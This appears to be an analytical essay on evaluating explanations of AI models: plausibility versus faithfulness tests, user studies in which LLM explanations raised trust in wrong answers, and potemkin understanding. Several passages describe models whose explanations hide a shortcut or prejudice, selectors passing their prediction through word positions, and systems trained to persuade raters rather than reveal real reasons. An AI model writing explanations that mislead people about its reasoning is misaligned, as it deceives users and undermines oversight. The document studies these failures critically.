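The test works roughly as it should when the model uses the intended evidence, but when the model uses a shortcut, the test gives an accurate explanation method a lower score and may favour an inaccurate one. Suppose a model uses the intended evidence in 80% of the test texts and a shortcut outside the target in the rest. A perfectly accurate method would score 80%, while a method that ignored the model and always highlighted the words people expect could score 100%. An evaluator who chose the higher-scoring method would get explanations that never reveal the shortcut.

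Wang and Wang demonstrated the penalty with a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. Each pixel contributes exactly its value times its weight to a digit's score, so the explanation was necessarily accurate. The pixel that contributed most always lay in the box around the digit, which gave a pointing game score of 100%. They then changed the weights of the pixel in the top left corner so that it contributed most for every digit. This raised the scores of all ten digits equally, so the classifier made the same predictions and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the pointing game score fell to 0%.

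The example is weaker evidence against the pointing game than it seems. A pixel that adds the same amount to every digit's score can't affect which digit the classifier picks, so it isn't a reason for choosing 7 over 1. If the method explained the probability of a digit instead of its raw score, the equal increases would cancel out and the corner pixel would get no credit.

Another of their experiments is closer to a real shortcut. They altered photographs in ways people can't see, so that an untrained neural network gave the right label to 99.96% of them, compared with 0.1% of the originals. Grad-CAM's heat maps for this network looked much less sensible than those for a trained one. A plausibility test would count this against Grad-CAM, but the untrained network had learned nothing about objects, so a heat map that outlined them would probably have been misleading.

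Wang and Wang argue that evaluators should blame such mismatches on the model, and that explanations exist to reveal them. This is right when the evaluator knows the method is accurate, as with the linear classifier. With a neural network, an inaccurate method can produce the same mismatch. Removing the target from the input helps separate the two causes. If the prediction stays the same, an explanation that misses the target is weak evidence against the method. Planting a shortcut tests the method more directly, because the evaluator knows what the model relies on.

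### Reading faithfulness tests as plausibility tests

Poerner et al. and Rychener et al. both present their tests as ways to compare explanations with what the model does. Rychener et al. reason that a model that can tell whether a paragraph answers a question must base its prediction on the sentence containing the answer. They anticipate the objection that this describes what a model should do rather than what it does, and reply that without the sentence the question has no answer, so the prediction changes.

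This doesn't follow, because the prediction changes only if the model responds to the missing answer, and one of the two models tested often still output "yes" without the sentence. Even a model with perfect accuracy could rely on something that happens to accompany the answers in the test set.

Using the same test to measure plausibility requires a different assumption, that readers would accept highlights inside the target as reasons and reject those outside it. The model doesn't have to use the target, and the method doesn't have to be accurate. Penalizing an accurate report of a shortcut such as "Kolstad" is then often correct, because most readers would probably not accept the shortcut as a reason.

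By this standard, the question-answering test is a reasonable but coarse measure of plausibility. The hybrid document test is weaker because it often rewards shortcuts and neutral words, but evaluators can use it to rank methods roughly after checking it with people. Neither test measures faithfulness unless the evaluator also shows that the model uses the target.

An evaluator should decide what a test measures before seeing the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to treat high scores as evidence of accurate explanations but blame low scores on readers' expectations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recommends evaluating both perceived plausibility and measured faithfulness, because the two don't necessarily improve together.

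### Whether people understand the model

People can find an explanation convincing and still not know what the model will do next. In the user study for *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions, that gain could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose by six points on one of the seven kinds of question and fell by two on another. A language model that took the same test matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so its results are a poor substitute for theirs.

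Even an explanation that includes all the words used to make a prediction can mislead people about how the model used them. Some classifiers have a selector that picks words from the text and a predictor that receives only those words. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether the decision could be predicted from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On film reviews, a separate classifier predicted the decision correctly 69% of the time for one such system and 54% for another, where chance is 50%. On news articles with four topics, it was correct 35–42% of the time, where chance is 25%.

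So the selector could be passing its own prediction to the predictor through the positions. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that their result doesn't prove this, and the pattern may have another cause, such as reviewers putting complaints near the end. But someone who sees "wonderful" highlighted will assume that the word's meaning affected the prediction, and the design of these systems doesn't guarantee that.

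To show that people understand a model, an evaluator should ask them to predict its output on inputs where the obvious reading of the explanation might be wrong. For the film reviews, people could predict whether the output changes when a sentence of praise moves from the beginning of a review to the end. If it changes and people didn't expect it to, the highlights have led them to believe a false account of the model.

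### When convincing explanations accompany wrong answers

Misplaced confidence does the most harm when the model is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to check the answer. Each saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. They were divided into five groups of 25, which differed in what was shown with each answer.

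| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. The data support this better for right answers than for wrong ones. Each percentage in the two acceptance columns comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of around seven points, or more if judgments by the same person are correlated. Both kinds of explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, twice the standard error. One-sided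 arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 points, and written reasoning didn't raise it.

Showing people arguments for and against an answer lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, which is promising but needs a larger study. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw no explanation and 40.9–43.9% for the other groups, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that explanations significantly increased false trust.

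The helpfulness ratings are more worrying, because people were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the written reasoning helpful. Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The paper's percentages imply that they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones when they found the written reasoning helpful, compared with 53% and 22% when they found it unhelpful. They gave the ratings after judging the answers, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer. Either way, a high rating was a poor sign that a participant could detect an error.

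The ratings also didn't reliably indicate where an explanation came from. People most often rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after R1 had answered. If a plausibility evaluation had included this question, the explanations with the weakest connection to R1's reasoning would have scored highest.

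*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations increased people's reliance on an AI's predictions without a meaningful gain in average accuracy. People who saw only the prediction already relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. With persuasive explanations, fewer people outperformed the AI, and decisions took longer. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites further studies in which people found explanations of wrong answers persuasive, and warns that such explanations can make errors harder to notice.

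But explanations can also help people find errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with the help of an AI's predictions. When they also saw a language model's explanation, they agreed with 89.2% of correct predictions, up from 62.5%, and corrected 47.5% of wrong ones, up from 27.5%. Experts' explanations helped less, raising the figures to 68.3% and 36.2%.

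Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% with the prediction alone to 72.5% with the language model's explanation. These figures imply that the AI was right 60% of the time. People with explanations therefore did better than the AI by itself, but they still missed more than half of its errors.

One likely reason for the difference is that LSAT questions mostly test reasoning about a short text, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text, whereas Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that participants couldn't check. If this is the reason, plausible explanations are most dangerous when people can't judge the answer themselves, which is also when they most need explanations. A study of this risk should include enough wrong answers, report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, and have a group that sees no explanation.

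### Whether the model understands the task

Schlegel and colleagues argue that being able to explain something is "a sufficient but not necessary indicator" of understanding it. They reason that explaining a label is harder than choosing it, so a system that explains well must also be good at the underlying task. They cite work in which classifiers trained to both predict and explain were more robust and relied less on accidental patterns in the data.

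That work suggests that explanations can be useful in training, but good explanations aren't sufficient evidence that a system understands its task. If a separate text generator writes the explanations, they could get excellent ratings even though the classifier uses a shortcut and will fail when the shortcut stops working.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* makes a similar argument about a different task, in which language models explain why people made certain choices. The paper distinguishes predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it, and identifying what produced it. Accurate predictions are evidence only that a model can predict choices, and high plausibility ratings are evidence only that it can write plausible reasons. A model could achieve both by predicting the choice and then writing a persuasive reason for it, without identifying what produced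 it. To claim more, researchers should specify what the explanation is supposed to identify, such as which information the person paid attention to, and provide evidence that a model could not produce just by writing persuasive reasons.

The paper doesn't discuss whether a classifier understands film reviews, but its comparison with a narrator is easy to adapt. An evaluator can give a second model only the text and the first model's label, and ask it to explain the label. If people find these explanations as convincing as the first model's own, the ratings are not evidence that the first model understands anything. Palod and colleagues' one-sided arguments were close to such a control, and people rated them helpful more often than the model's own reasoning.

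Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, analyze why a good explanation is better evidence of understanding in a person than in a model. Someone who wrongly believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and also write wrong haikus. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of them. Mancoridis and colleagues call the smallest set of such questions a keystone. Let *f* be a way of interpreting a concept, which accepts or rejects each possible example or definition *x*, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. If *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have, a keystone *S* satisfies:

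$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

The guarantee covers only interpretations that people can have. A language model might answer every question in *S* correctly and still fail elsewhere in a way no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the legendary fake villages. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it when completing a poem, and then correctly stated that its words didn't rhyme.

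In tests on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given constraints, and 40% of the time to edit one as asked. Their error rate for recognizing examples was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is chance, so about 27% of those answers were wrong.

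All seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, so these rates are not evidence about current systems. The framework also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, but students often memorize definitions they can't apply. A fair comparison between models and people would require giving people the same tasks. The main argument doesn't depend on the rates, though. A system's correct explanation is evidence of understanding only if systems of its kind can usually apply what they explain, and this has to be tested.

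An evaluator can turn a film-review classifier's explanation into a test. If the model's explanation for a positive label is that the writer praises the acting, the evaluator can rewrite the review so that the writer criticizes only the acting, or move the same praise into a review of a different kind of film. A model that understands reviews should classify both reviews sensibly. Good results on many such tests would support the claim that the model understands its task, whether or not its explanations are convincing.

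### Is it wrong to aim for plausibility?

In their paper on selectors and predictors, Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that pursuing plausibility is an ethical problem. People explain things for different purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame or justifying a decision. Persuading the listener serves the explainer's interests. Someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand how the model reached it, not to be persuaded that it was correct, even if it was. They therefore see a conflict of interest when developers make persuasion a goal of the explanation. If the model is wrong, they compare an explanation built to persuade to an intentional lie, and one built without this aim to an innocent mistake.

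The usual reply is that an accurate explanation is useless if nobody can follow it. Dembinsky and colleagues found that most authors include plausibility among the aims of explanation because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to non-experts, and suggests using language models to translate them into plain language. It adds that these translations can leave things out or invent causes, so someone has to check them against the original, and that acting on an unfaithful explanation isn't safe.

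This reply supports making explanations understandable, which Jacovi and Goldberg also want. In their view, people who understand a model's steps can decide for themselves whether those steps are reasonable. The disagreement is about whether developers should try to make people approve of the steps. The explanation "the system relied on the author's surname" is easy to follow and makes the classifier look bad. Rewriting it to sound more reasonable would raise its plausibility score and remove what the reader most needs to know.

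The objection also depends on what the explanation is meant to convince people of. Highlighting "masterpiece" in "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie" is convincing because it helps the reader see the model's mistake. The ethical problem is much greater when raters reward explanations that make the prediction seem right, which is another argument for asking them only about the reason for the prediction.

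Developers can measure plausibility without maximizing it. They can first discard explanations that fail accuracy tests, then use plausibility to choose among the rest. This is defensible as long as the tests catch explanations that leave out an embarrassing reason.

### Training on a plausibility score

The risk grows when developers use the score as a training target. Schlegel and colleagues note that researchers optimize for whatever a benchmark measures, and that classifiers have achieved high accuracy on benchmarks by exploiting accidental patterns. They propose training a metric on people's judgments of explanations but leave open whether the metric would also learn such patterns. If longer explanations got better ratings in its training data, a system optimized for the metric could learn to write longer explanations whose reasons are no better.

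Training on gold rationales could hide a shortcut, as a film review invented by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. The review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model wrongly classifies it as negative because of the word "Iran", and would predict positive if the film were about Hawaii. Annotators would not give a country's name as a reason, so a selector trained to imitate them learns to highlight "disappointed" instead. The explanation gets a better overlap score, but it makes the model's prejudice look like an innocent misreading.

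To fix this, they have the model predict from the full text before a selector picks the words, then check that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. This stops the selector from determining the prediction and guarantees that the highlighted words support it, but the words may still leave out the real reason. In the example, "disappointed" could well pass this check, since that word alone probably leads to a negative prediction. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reveal the problem, but only an evaluator who suspected "Iran" would try it.

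Chan and colleagues' user study included two methods with added training on gold rationales. A2R+P misled readers but SGT+P mostly didn't, which is some evidence that training on human rationales doesn't always mislead people. A2R+P's overlap score was high, however, so the problem couldn't be detected from that score.

Training on people's approval may have a similar effect. Palod and colleagues suspect that one-sided arguments are persuasive partly because developers train language models to give responses that users like, but their study didn't test this. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* lists generators optimized for a judge's plausibility ratings among systems that could do well in an evaluation without identifying real reasons.

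A developer who trains on a plausibility score should evaluate the result with a different measure and with people whose ratings weren't used in training. The evaluation should compare the system before and after training, using the same inputs and including wrong predictions. If ratings rise but people are no better at predicting the model's outputs or noticing its errors, training has probably made the explanations more persuasive but no more informative.
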